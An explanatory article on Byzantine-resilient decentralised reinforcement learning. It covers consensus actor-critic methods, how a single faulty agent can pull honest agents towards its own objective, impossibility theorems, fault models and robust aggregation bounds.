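# Byzantine-resilient decentralised reinforcement learning: how agents without a central server keep learning when some are faulty or hostile

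## How agents learn together without a server, and how one faulty agent misleads them

Byzantine-resilient decentralised reinforcement learning is a field of machine learning that draws on reinforcement learning and fault-tolerant computing. It studies teams of agents that learn by trial and error and send their estimates directly to one another, when some of the agents may be faulty or hostile. An agent is any program that acts and learns from the results, such as the controller of a robot or a car. "Decentralised" means that no server gathers the agents' results and sends back a combined answer. Computer scientists call a component "Byzantine" if it may do anything, including sending different false information to different partners.

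### Learning from reward

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r$ at every step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action only. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's way of behaving: the probability with which it picks each action in each state. From time $t$ onwards, the agent collects a return

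$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

in which later rewards count for less. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a feel for the size of the effect: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

The value function is the return that an agent can expect from a state if it keeps to its policy, and the Q-value is the same expectation once the first action is fixed as well:

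$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a].$$

The difference $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, the advantage, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Agents start out ignorant of all these quantities and estimate them from experience, mostly by way of the temporal-difference (TD) error

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

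The error $\delta_t$ compares the old estimate for a state with a slightly better informed one, the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If $\delta_t$ is positive, things went better than estimated, and the agent raises $V(s_t)$ by a small fraction $\eta$ of the error. Most interesting tasks have too many states for a table of values, so the agent instead stores a formula with adjustable parameters $v$ and corrects those. The simplest such formula is a weighted sum of features, $V(s;v) = v^\top \varphi(s)$.

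The policy has parameters too, $\theta$, and the agent wants to move them in the direction that increases the expected return $J(\theta)$. The policy gradient supplies the direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big(Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)\big)\big].$$

In words: make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. An actor-critic method joins the two kinds of learning. The critic is the value estimate, the actor is the policy, and the TD error does duty for the unknown advantage:

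$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\delta_t \nabla_v V(s_t;v), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\delta_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Designers make the actor's step size $\beta$ much smaller than the critic's $\eta$ so that the critic can keep up with the policy it evaluates. The actor uses only the critic's estimates to improve the policy, so anyone who can corrupt the critic can steer the policy without changing it directly.

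### One environment, or a copy for each

Teams of agents can have a learning problem in common in two quite different ways.

In the private-reward setting, the agents act in one environment and each sees only its own reward. Robots that must move into formation are an example, and Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used such a task to demonstrate their algorithm. Every robot observes the whole state and everybody's actions, but how well a robot is scoring is known to that robot alone. The goal is the average reward of the team of $n$ agents,

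$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \tfrac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r^i_{t+1}\Big].$$

In the shared-task setting, each agent practises the same task in its own copy of the environment. Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all learn to drive. The vehicles exchange policy parameters and gradients so that each needs to drive less to learn. They do not share the raw recordings, because video and sensor data are bulky and may fall under privacy restrictions.

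The difference matters when agents cannot be sure which others to trust. A car that distrusted every other car could still learn to drive, only more slowly. A robot in the formation task that ignored its team would be worse off, because it sees only its own reward and could not find out the team's average, which is part of how its goal is defined. A hostile robot can also do damage through its movements, whereas a hostile car can only send bad messages because it practises in a separate environment.

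### Doing without the server

A central server makes cooperation easy. In the shared task, each agent estimates a gradient from its own trials and sends it to the server, which combines the estimates, updates the policy and broadcasts the result. A trustworthy server can also discard suspicious estimates. For the private-reward setting, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* that a central controller could receive all the rewards and choose every agent's actions, which would reduce the problem to an ordinary MDP for a single large agent.

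There are several reasons to do without a server. It is a single point of failure, and Jordan and colleagues find it odd to protect against faulty participants by adding one that must never be faulty. It also needs an owner whom all the other participants trust, and agents from different organisations may not have one. Zhang and colleagues add that in sensor networks and traffic systems a central controller often does not exist or would be expensive to install, and that it becomes a communication bottleneck as the team grows. Some agents may also want to keep their rewards private.

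Without a server, agents exchange estimates with their neighbours over a network. They alternate between a local learning step and a consensus step, in which each agent replaces its estimate with a combination of its own and its neighbours' estimates. Zhang and colleagues devised the best-known version for the private-reward setting. In the form with discounted returns, agent $i$ keeps three sets of parameters: $v^i$ for the team's value function, $\lambda^i$ for a model $\bar r(s,a;\lambda^i)$ of the team's average reward, and $\theta^i$ for its own policy. Each time step then runs as follows.

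1. The agent observes the new state, the joint action and its private reward $r^i_{t+1}$.
2. It computes a TD error from that private reward and takes a critic step, which gives a provisional $\tilde v^i$. It also nudges its reward model towards $r^i_{t+1}$, which gives a provisional $\tilde\lambda^i$.
3. It computes a second TD error, this time with the modelled team reward in place of its own, and uses it to update its policy $\theta^i$.
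4. It sends $\tilde v^i$ and $\tilde\lambda^i$ to its neighbours and averages what it has and what it receives:

$$v^i_{t+1} = \sum_j c(i,j)\,\tilde v^j_t, \qquad \lambda^i_{t+1} = \sum_j c(i,j)\,\tilde\lambda^j_t,$$

where the weights $c(i,j)$ are non-negative, add up to one for each receiver, and are zero for agents with no link to it.

Agents can learn a model of the team's mean reward without revealing their own rewards. Each agent fits the model to its own reward, and the agents repeatedly average their models. This works because the mean of a set of rewards is the number with the smallest average squared distance to them, so the local updates together move the model towards the team's mean. Lee and Panagou describe the local steps as biased on their own, with the averaging (consensus) step compensating for the bias. Zhang and colleagues proved that the scheme converges when the critic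 is linear in its parameters. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents it as a standard method, and *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) uses the same weighted average of critic parameters in a deep-learning algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues also listed robustness against malicious attacks among the advantages of a decentralised design. This is partly right, because an attacker can no longer bring down the whole system by capturing one controller. But every agent's numbers now go directly into its neighbours' critics, and step 4 includes no check on them.

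### Byzantine agents

The worst kind of faulty participant is called "Byzantine", after a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the story, divisions of an army are camped around an enemy city, and their generals must agree on a plan by messenger. Some generals may be traitors, who "may do anything they wish". Lamport, Shostak and Pease required that all loyal generals decide on the same plan and that a few traitors be unable to make them adopt a bad one. They thought the second requirement was hard to make precise because it depends on defining a bad plan.

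The problem is hard mostly because a traitor can tell different people different things. Suppose one of three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, is a traitor. A loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but his colleague tells him the commander said "retreat". He cannot tell whether the colleague is lying about a loyal commander or the commander gave them different orders. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with unsigned messages, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. With unforgeable signatures, the problem is solvable for any number of traitors.

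In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalled that he presented the problem as a story to attract attention to it. He first planned to make the generals Albanian, because Albania was then a closed country and he hoped no Albanian would be around to object. A colleague, Jack Goldberg, reminded him that Albanians also live elsewhere, and Lamport made the generals Byzantine instead.

In reinforcement learning, the definition of a Byzantine agent has to cover its actions as well as its messages. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) defines a Byzantine agent as one that sends arbitrary information, generally different for each neighbour, and follows an arbitrary policy. An honest agent follows the prescribed algorithm. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a robot with corrupted memory and a robot under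 an enemy's control both qualify. Several Byzantine agents may also collude. Some faults are milder, and designers can choose to plan for those instead.

### What plain averaging does with one stubborn number

Four agents, all linked to each other, each hold one number. Three are honest and start at 2. In every round, each honest agent replaces its number with the plain average of all four. The fourth agent sends 10 in every round, regardless of what it receives.

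After one round the honest agents stand at $(2+2+2+10)/4 = 4$. If the fourth agent were honest it would now be at 4 too, and the matter would rest there, with a fair average of the four starting values. But it sends 10 again. With $x_k$ for the honest agents' common value after $k$ rounds,

$$x_{k+1} = \frac{3x_k + 10}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 10 - x_{k+1} = \tfrac{3}{4}\,(10 - x_k).$$

The gap between the honest agents' values and 10 shrinks by a quarter each round. The honest agents move to 5.5, then to about 6.6. They reach 8.1 after five rounds and about 9.55 after ten. In the limit they all agree on 10, whatever values they started with.

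A larger team only delays the result. Among a hundred agents with equal weights, the gap shrinks by one per cent a round and halves in about 69 rounds, but it still goes to zero. The fourth agent can also bring the average of the four to 10 immediately by sending a single message of 34, though this is more conspicuous.

In the real loop, honest agents keep getting fresh evidence from their rewards, but this protects them only a little, and less as training goes on. Suppose that before each averaging every honest agent moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way back towards 2. The honest agents then settle at $(10 + 6\eta)/(1 + 3\eta)$, which is about 8.15 for $\eta = 0.1$ and about 9.77 for $\eta = 0.01$. The usual convergence proofs for such algorithms need step sizes that shrink towards zero, because otherwise the noise in the rewards never dies out. The weight on the neighbours' messages does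 not shrink, so the rewards correct the honest agents less and less while the stubborn agent's influence stays the same.

### One adversary against consensus actor-critic learning

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that the same thing happens to the full actor-critic loop. They asked whether one participant could stop the loop from converging or, worse, make the others optimise an objective of its choosing. Their adversary deviates from the protocol only by skipping the consensus step. It still takes the ordinary local learning steps, using its own reward or an invented one, and sends the same parameters to all its neighbours.

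The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Value function and team-reward model are linear in bounded features, with no feature redundant. All agents use the same features.
- Rewards are bounded, every policy gives every action some probability, and the state keeps moving through the whole state space under any policy.
- The network is connected on average over time, and any weight above zero stays above some fixed minimum.
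- Step sizes shrink at the usual rates, the actor's faster than the critic's.
- Exactly one agent is an adversary, and it has a well-defined objective.

Except for the last, these conditions are much like those under which the loop works properly when every agent is honest, so the attack doesn't depend on any other weakness in the set-up.

The first theorem holds the policies fixed and looks at the critics. With probability one, all agents' value parameters converge to the single solution $v$ of

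$$\Phi^\top D \left( R^{\,j} + \gamma P \Phi v - \Phi v \right) = 0,$$

where $\Phi$ holds the features of all the states, $D$ the frequencies with which the team visits them, $P$ the transition probabilities, and $R^{\,j}$ the expected rewards of agent $j$, the adversary. This is the equation that TD learning solves for a lone learner with reward $R^{\,j}$. In a healthy team the average reward of all the agents would stand in that place. The honest agents' rewards have dropped out of the equation altogether, and they drop out of the corresponding equation for the team-reward model as well.

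The argument has three steps. First, all parameters stay bounded. Second, the adversary's parameters converge exactly as they would if it were alone, because it uses nothing from the other agents. Third, the consensus step drives the disagreement between agents to zero. The other agents' parameters must therefore converge to the adversary's. This is the four-number example with a learning process in place of the constant 10.

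The second theorem allows the policies to change too. Each honest actor follows its policy gradient, with a TD error computed from the corrupted reward model and the corrupted critic, until its policy converges. The team ends up at or near a local optimum of the adversary's objective. Figura and colleagues note that linear models leave an approximation error, so even the adversary may not get its exact best policy.

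The simulation placed five agents on a six-by-six grid, which gives about 60 million joint states. At each step, an agent could move left, right, up or down, or stay. It lost one point for each row and column between it and its own target cell, and one for each neighbouring agent it collided with. Every agent could communicate with every other, and the honest ones gave each of the five estimates a weight of 1/5. Training ran for 200 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, each starting from random positions. The actor, critic and reward model were neural networks with two hidden layers, whereas the theorems cover only the linear case.

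Without an adversary, all five agents learned near-optimal policies and reached their targets. When agent 1 acted as an adversary by skipping the consensus step, it still learned a near-optimal policy, but the other four did badly. In the final positions that Figura and colleagues show, only agent 1 is on its target. This happens because agent 1's reward depends on the other agents only through collisions, so a critic that estimates agent 1's return trains them to avoid agent 1 but not to reach their own targets.

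This experiment covers one small task with one network layout, and the published results are learning curves and end positions. It doesn't show how large the damage would be in a different system. It is enough to show that the damage can happen, though the theorems are the main evidence for that.

The result is more worrying than its small scale suggests, for two reasons. First, the adversary in the simulation did not lie about its reward. It pursued only that reward and ignored the other agents' messages. A robot with a broken receiver and a working transmitter would run exactly the same algorithm, and the team would end up pursuing that robot's objective without anyone intending harm. Second, the honest agents get little warning, because their reward estimates converged in the attacked team too, though more slowly. The team meets the first of the two demands on the Byzantine generals, agreement,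 but fails the second.

Private rewards make an attack hard for an honest agent to detect. The agent sees the team's estimate keep drifting away from the one it would form from its own reward, but it would see the same drift if every agent were honest and their rewards differed.

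## Deciding which faults to survive and what can be promised

An honest agent cannot tell an attack from a genuine difference in rewards, so a team cannot survive every fault and still learn exactly what it would have learned undisturbed. The designer therefore has to choose a fault model, which specifies what the faulty parts of the system may do, and a promise, which specifies what the honest agents will achieve despite them. A fault model that allows the adversary to do more limits the designer to a weaker promise.

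### Choices in the fault model

Faults may lie in the agents or in the links between them. In an edge attack, every agent follows the algorithm, but somebody alters or drops messages on the way. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) allows at most F corrupted links in the whole network in each round of communication. These can mislead up to 2F agents per round, because the agents at both ends of a link may receive false values. A model with Byzantine agents can also cover a corrupted link by counting the agent at one end as Byzantine. That agent then uses up part of the fault limit, and the guarantee no longer covers it, even though it followed the algorithm.

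A limit F on Byzantine agents can apply to the whole network or to each neighbourhood. The neighbourhood version allows more faults overall. In a network of 100 agents with ten neighbours each, nine Byzantine agents can respect a limit of one per neighbourhood, provided that no honest agent has two of them as neighbours. The designer then has to make assumptions about where the Byzantine agents are as well as how many there are. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, go further and call the share of Byzantine agents in the network irrelevant. They add up the weight that each honest agent's consensus step gives to its Byzantine neighbours, and plan for the largest total, $\delta_{\max}$. One Byzantine agent with heavily weighted links to every honest agent can therefore have more influence than many with lightly weighted links.

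If the same agents stay Byzantine throughout, honest agents can keep records and expel offenders. The algorithm in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) drops any agent that sends an impossibly large value from the calculation and lowers the fault limit by one. Jordan and colleagues let the Byzantine set change in every iteration, as long as its share of the team stays below the limit. Records are then useless because an agent that was Byzantine in one iteration may be honest in the next.

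Most work in this field assumes that Byzantine agents know everything, including the algorithm, the honest agents' parameters and who else is Byzantine. A designer who assumed they knew less would have to predict correctly what they would not find out. The usual models instead limit what Byzantine agents can do. In the models of Jordan and colleagues and of He and colleagues, for example, they cannot interfere with messages between two honest agents.

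A server receives one message from each agent, so each Byzantine agent can send it only one false message. Without a server, a Byzantine agent can send a different false message to every neighbour, which makes honest agents that started out equal diverge. This lowers the fraction of faulty agents that can be tolerated. Jordan and colleagues need it to stay below 1/2 with a server and below 1/4 without one. Agents can regain the server's advantage if every pair has a link and fewer than a third are Byzantine. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) point out in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* that the agents can then use a Byzantine broadcast protocol, which gives all honest agents the same version of every message, and run any server algorithm on top of it. In a sparser network, digital signatures could serve a similar purpose, but He and colleagues object that the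 traffic grows with the square of the number of agents and that every agent needs an identity known to all the others.

Byzantine agents may also misbehave through their actions in the shared environment. Hairi and colleagues assume that Byzantine agents follow the agreed policy when they act and lie only in their messages. This is a strong assumption in the private-reward setting, the only setting where the issue matters. A Byzantine robot that blocks a doorway changes the rewards the honest robots can obtain, so the value of the honest robots' policy is undefined until we specify how the Byzantine robot moves.

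Finally, a fault may corrupt stored parameters. Jordan and colleagues assume that no agent, not even a Byzantine one, can alter its stored state. They need this assumption because the set of Byzantine agents changes in their model, so an agent could otherwise corrupt its own parameters while Byzantine and pass them on later as an honest agent. The assumption excludes a robot with corrupted memory, which would count as Byzantine in a model with a fixed set of faulty agents.

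### What a designer can promise

Agreement means that the differences between honest agents' estimates shrink to zero. This is a weak guarantee on its own, since the honest agents that followed a stubborn neighbour to the number 10 also reached agreement. Even when agents agree, their common value may keep changing and never settle.

Exact convergence means that the estimates reach the same limit as they would with no attack. If some agents are Byzantine, the target needs care, because honest agents may never learn anything about a faulty agent's objective. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) gives this as the reason for replacing the average over all agents with the average over the honest ones. Neighbourhood convergence is weaker: the estimates settle within some distance of the right answer. Whether this is worth having depends on the distance.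 For non-convex learning problems, He and colleagues prove convergence to a neighbourhood of a stationary point whose size is of order

$$\frac{\delta_{\max}\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2},$$

where $\zeta^2$ bounds the heterogeneity of the honest agents' gradients. In this formula $\gamma$ is not the discount factor but a measure of how well the honest agents are connected to each other, from 0 if their network falls apart to 1 if all of them are linked.

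An ε-stationary point is a set of policy parameters at which the gradient of the expected return has length at most ε. Jordan and colleagues guarantee that most, but not all, honest agents reach such a point, in the root-mean-square sense. For example, if 20 out of 100 agents are Byzantine and the guarantee covers 76 honest agents, the other four honest agents have no guarantee, and nobody can say beforehand which four. When all agents share a task, an honest agent could also reach such a point alone, so the guarantee is useful only if working together takes fewer trials per agent.

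Liu and colleagues prefer to measure the distance to the best parameters, because gradients and costs change with the scale of the objective. Doubling every reward doubles the gradient of the return but does not change the best policy, so a value of ε means little unless the size of the rewards is also known.

All these promises can also be stronger or weaker with respect to time. An almost-sure limit guarantees that the estimates converge with probability one, but not how quickly. A finite-time rate bounds the error after a given number of steps or samples, which is what someone with a training budget needs.

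| Promise | What the honest agents get | What stays open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Their estimates come together | Which value they share, and whether it settles | Hairi and colleagues |
| Neighbourhood convergence | Estimates within some distance of the right answer | Whether that distance is small enough to be useful | He and colleagues |
| Exact convergence | The same limit as without an attack | Nothing about the limit, but often the time needed | Lee and Panagou, for edge attacks |
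| ε-stationary point for most honest agents | A policy that small changes can barely improve | Whether a much better policy exists, and which agents miss out | Jordan and colleagues |
| Almost-sure limit | Convergence with probability one | How long it takes | Lee and Panagou |
| Finite-time rate | An error bound for a given number of steps or samples | Often the constants in the bound | Jordan and colleagues |

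### Four reports that no algorithm can sort out

Teams with private rewards cannot guarantee exact convergence when even one agent may be Byzantine. For example, a team of four may want the average of its honest agents' rewards. The agents report rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 8, and at most one of them is Byzantine.

If the fourth agent is lying, the honest average is 0. If the first agent is lying, the honest agents hold 0, 0 and 8, and their average is 8/3. The second and third agents are honest and receive the same messages in both cases, so they must give the same answer $x$. The two errors, $|x - 0|$ and $|x - 8/3|$, add up to at least 8/3, so at least one of them is 4/3 or more.

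A better algorithm does not help, even a randomised one, because its answer has the same distribution in both cases and the expected errors still add up to at least 8/3. More data does not help either, because the other agents still cannot observe a private reward. Signatures would stop a liar from telling different agents different things, but this liar can sign one false report and send it to everyone.

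The trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest reports and averages the rest, gives 0 here. This is correct if the fourth agent is lying, but off by 8/3 if the first is. An answer of 4/3 has the smallest worst-case error but is wrong in both cases.

The same reasoning works for any team. Let F of the $n$ agents report $D$ and the others report 0. If the ones that report $D$ are lying, the honest average is 0. If F of the others are lying, it is $FD/(n-F)$. Any answer therefore errs by at least

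$$\frac{F\,D}{2\,(n-F)}$$

in one of the two cases. The unavoidable error grows with the disagreement between the agents and with the faulty fraction. In reinforcement learning it also accumulates over time. If the four agents receive these rewards at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, each value is 100 times the average reward, and the smallest possible worst-case error in the value function is about 133.

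### The theorem for evaluating a policy

Hairi and colleagues proved this limit for policy evaluation, the part of the actor-critic loop in which the agents estimate the value of a fixed policy. Their assumptions mostly help the honest agents. Every agent can talk to every other and sees the full state. The state space is finite, rewards are bounded and free of noise, and more than two-thirds of the agents are honest. The Byzantine agents, at most F in the whole network, act as they should and can only send false parameters, which may differ from one recipient to another. Because the limit holds even against such a weak adversary, it also holds against any stronger one.

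An algorithm is correct here if, whatever the Byzantine agents send, it brings every honest agent's parameters to the solution for the honest agents' average reward, with an expected squared error that goes to zero. The theorem is that no correct algorithm exists if F is at least one.

For the proof, let agent $i$ receive the reward $i$ in every state and for every action. Agent 1 is Byzantine in one run and agent $n$ in another, but the Byzantine agent follows the algorithm faithfully in each. The average reward of the honest agents is $(2 + \dots + n)/(n-1) = (n+2)/2$ in the first run and $(1 + \dots + (n-1))/(n-1) = n/2$ in the second. Agents 2 to $n-1$ receive the same information in both runs, yet a correct algorithm would have to lead them to different values. The formula that Hairi and colleagues print for the solution seems to lack a matrix inverse that the usual solution of TD learning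 contains. The argument still holds, because the exact value functions, $\frac{n+2}{2(1-\gamma)}$ and $\frac{n}{2(1-\gamma)}$, where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor, also differ.

Nobody lies in this proof, yet its goal excludes the reward of an agent that did no harm. A less strict goal, the average of all the agents' true rewards, leads to the same contradiction. If all four reports of 0, 0, 0 and 8 are true, that average is 2. If the first agent's true reward is 8 but it reports 0, the average is 4, although the messages are the same.

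Hairi and colleagues then set a weaker goal, a weighted average of the honest agents' rewards with non-negative weights that add up to one. They prove that with $h$ honest agents, no algorithm can guarantee more than $h - F$ positive weights. For example, suppose one of four agents with rewards 1, 2, 2 and 4 is Byzantine. Any weighted average of the honest rewards lies between 1 and 2 if the last agent is Byzantine, and between 2 and 4 if the first one is. The two middle agents cannot tell these cases apart, so they must settle on 2 in both. When the honest rewards are 1, 2 and 2, the average can be 2 only if the agent with reward 1 has zero weight.

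So a resilient team may have to ignore an honest member whose rewards are unusual. For example, if only one robot can sense a hazard, its reward will differ sharply from everybody else's, and its teammates won't be able to tell it from a robot that is lying.

Hairi and colleagues propose Byzantine-tolerant decentralised TD learning for what remains achievable. At every step, an honest agent collects its neighbours' parameters and takes the trimmed mean. It then adds a TD correction computed from its own reward and its own previous parameter, and confines the result to a fixed range. With rewards up to 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a feature of size 1, the range extends to 2,000, although no true value can exceed 100. Expelling agents that send parameters outside this range will therefore catch only those sending crudely false values.

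The proof covers only the case where each agent has a single parameter and step sizes shrink towards zero, and it shows only that the agents reach agreement. Hairi and colleagues say that the value the agents share may not converge. They also do not show that their algorithm attains the $h-F$ positive weights their theorem allows.

Hairi and colleagues tested their algorithm on Simple Spread, a simulated task in which agents should cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Ten agents, two of them Byzantine, moved at random while they learned to evaluate that random policy. The researchers measured the Bellman error (the mean squared TD error under the honest agents' average reward) and the disagreement among honest agents. They compared their algorithm with five other ways of combining messages under three attacks: random noise, an attack tailored to the trimmed mean, and one tailored to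 Krum, a rule that selects the message closest to most of the others. Their algorithm did best overall. Under the attack on the trimmed mean, its Bellman error was comparable to that of plain averaging without any attack. Agents that used Krum agreed closely but had large Bellman errors under all three attacks, so agreement alone is little evidence that agents have learned well.

This result is encouraging, but the proof does not cover the experiment, in which the agents had 40 features instead of one and a constant step size of 0.1. Nor does the result contradict the impossibility, which concerns the worst case. In Simple Spread, the landmark reward depends on the agent closest to each landmark. If all agents share that part of the reward, as the description suggests, their rewards differ only through collisions, and trimming does little harm to a team with similar rewards.

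### Ways round the limit

The argument depends on honest agents that differ, a goal that weighs them equally, and an adversary that controls what an agent reports about itself. Removing any one of these conditions makes it possible to avoid the conclusion.

**Identical tasks.** If all honest agents have the same objective, the average of their objectives is the same whichever of them the team leaves out. Jordan and colleagues assume this shared-task setting. Honest messages still differ because each agent estimates its gradient from its own random trials, and Byzantine agents can hide in that noise. More trials reduce the noise but not true differences between objectives. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) shows this for learning with a server. When agents send fresh noisy gradients, an error from the noise remains however long training lasts, but when they send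 a running average of their gradients, only the error due to heterogeneity remains.

**Redundant objectives.** The honest agents' objectives may differ as long as they have the same optimum. Gupta and Vaidya (2020) showed in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* that a team can minimise the honest agents' total cost exactly if and only if their costs are redundant. In the formulation of Liu and colleagues, this means that any group of $n-F$ agents must have the same optimum as each of its subgroups of $n-2F$ or more. Sensors that each observe part of an object satisfy this if any $n-2F$ of them can together identify it.

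Noise and small differences spoil exact redundancy, so Liu and colleagues allow the best points of the group and the subgroup to lie up to ε apart. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer within ε of the honest agents' best point unless the costs have this approximate redundancy. They also prove that an answer within 2ε is possible when the costs do have it.

The first result rests on the same two-case argument, but its proof uses a more damaging false report than the four-agent example. Suppose the honest rewards are 0, 0 and 8, with average 8/3, and the Byzantine agent reports −8 instead of 0. The team then cannot rule out that the honest rewards are 0, 0 and −8, with average −8/3. The two possible averages are now 16/3 apart, so the unavoidable error doubles to 8/3. The average of 0, 0 and 8 moves by the same amount when the agent with 8 drops out.

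To reach 2ε, the algorithm in the proof finds the best point of every group of $n-F$ agents and picks the group whose best point moves least when F members drop out. With 13 agents, 3 of them Byzantine, there are 286 groups to compare. With 100 agents and 20 Byzantine ones there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$, and Liu and colleagues themselves call the method impractical. They also analyse gradient descent in which a server discards the F longest gradients. It is cheap, but the bound is looser: for 13 agents with 3 Byzantine ones, even under the most favourable curvature, it is 39ε. Without a server, *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) requires

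$$\frac{F}{n-F} < \Big(\sqrt{1+\lambda/\mu}-1\Big)^2,$$

where $\lambda \le \mu$ are the lower and upper bounds on the curvature of the costs. At best, with $\lambda=\mu$, the method tolerates Byzantine agents up to about 15 per cent of the team, and at $\lambda = \mu/2$ less than 5 per cent.

How much redundancy helps a team with private rewards depends on whether the team wants to find the best joint policy or evaluate a given one. Agents whose rewards favour the same policy have enough redundancy to find the best one. To evaluate a policy, the average reward must stay the same whichever agents the team leaves out. This requires every agent to have the same expected reward, which again limits the designer to identical tasks.

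**Unequal weights.** Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, gave up the equal average several years before Hairi and colleagues did so for reinforcement learning, and showed that agents can achieve the weaker goal of optimising an unequally weighted average. Their method assumes convex costs of a single number, a link between every pair of agents, and $n > 3F$. Each agent broadcasts its whole cost function. The agents then look for a point where the slopes balance after discarding up to F of the steepest upward slopes and F of the steepest downward ones. The result is optimal for some weighted average in which at least $h-F$ honest agents have a weight of $1/n$ or more. For the reports 0, 0, 0 and 8, with squared distance as the cost, the method gives 0, so the fourth agent has zero weight even if it is honest.

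The restriction to a single number is serious because a policy network has thousands of parameters. Liu and colleagues knew of comparable results in several dimensions only for special classes of costs, such as quadratic ones. In the second part of their report, Su and Vaidya combined unequal weights with redundancy. Each agent's cost is a mixture of a few common functions, and a distributed algorithm can use the overlap between their optima.

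An adversary that can corrupt only links is weaker than one that controls agents, because every agent's report is true when sent and the team only has to recover it. Agents can compare copies that arrive by different routes, and Lee and Panagou use this to prove almost-sure exact convergence.

Trusted data would also help. Ruan and colleagues mention methods in which a server scores each message against its own clean data set. An agent's own trials can play a similar role in the shared-task setting, but nothing can in the private-reward setting, because only the agent that receives a reward sees it.

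### How the error grows with heterogeneity

When none of these options is available, some error is unavoidable, and the question is how much. The most precise answers come from supervised learning with a trusted server. They are also relevant to teams without a server, because a server could use the agents' messages to simulate any decentralised algorithm, so no decentralised algorithm can beat the best server-based method.

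The results measure heterogeneity with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. For every setting of the parameters, the average squared distance between an honest agent's gradient and the honest average gradient must be at most

$$G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \text{honest average gradient} \rVert^2.$$

$G$ measures disagreement that persists at the team's optimum, and $B$ measures disagreement that grows with the distance from it. Earlier work used $G$ alone. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) showed that $G$ alone fails even for least-squares regression with two data points, because one agent's gradient grows with the parameter while the other's stays at zero, so no fixed $G$ is large enough to bound their disagreement.

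They then proved that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if the faulty fraction is below $1/(2+B^2)$, and that the honest agents' loss must in the worst case exceed its minimum by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{F}{n-(2+B^2)F}\cdot G^2,$$

where $\mu$ is now the lower bound on the curvature of the average loss. The breakdown point is the familiar one-half only if $B = 0$. It falls to a third at $B = 1$ and to a sixth at $B = 2$. For 13 agents with 3 Byzantine ones, the middle factor is 0.43 at $B=0$, 0.75 at $B=1$, and 3 at $B^2 = 2$. At $B^2 = 7/3$ no guarantee is possible.

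The proof repeats the two-case argument with three groups of agents that have bowl-shaped losses. The middle group is honest in both cases, a different outer group is Byzantine in each, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the cases. The reports 0, 0, 0 and 8 are a small example. With the loss $\tfrac12(x-r_i)^2$, the honest rewards 0, 0 and 8 give $G^2 = 128/9$, and the formula gives 8/9, exactly the excess loss from an error of 4/3. If the Byzantine agent reports −8 instead of 0, it forces an excess loss four times as large, so the bound gives the right growth but not the best constant.

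The bound also depends on how messages are combined. Ruan and colleagues describe an aggregation rule by a number $\kappa$ such that the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest messages. No rule can have $\kappa$ below $F/(n-2F)$. Leaving noise aside, they prove matching upper and lower bounds of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ on the remaining error, measured as a squared gradient length. Inserting the smallest possible $\kappa$ gives the same dependence on $F$, $n$, $G$ and $B$ as the bound of Allouah and colleagues. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a heterogeneity bound in a similar way, from two learning problems with different optima for which a legitimate aggregation rule returns identical results.

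These are worst cases, and results in practice can be better. Allouah and colleagues trained a regression model with 7 honest and 3 Byzantine agents, gave each honest agent a single, different data point, and tested four known attacks. A robust form of gradient descent still learned the task, although the older theory, which uses only $G$, offered no guarantee for this setup.

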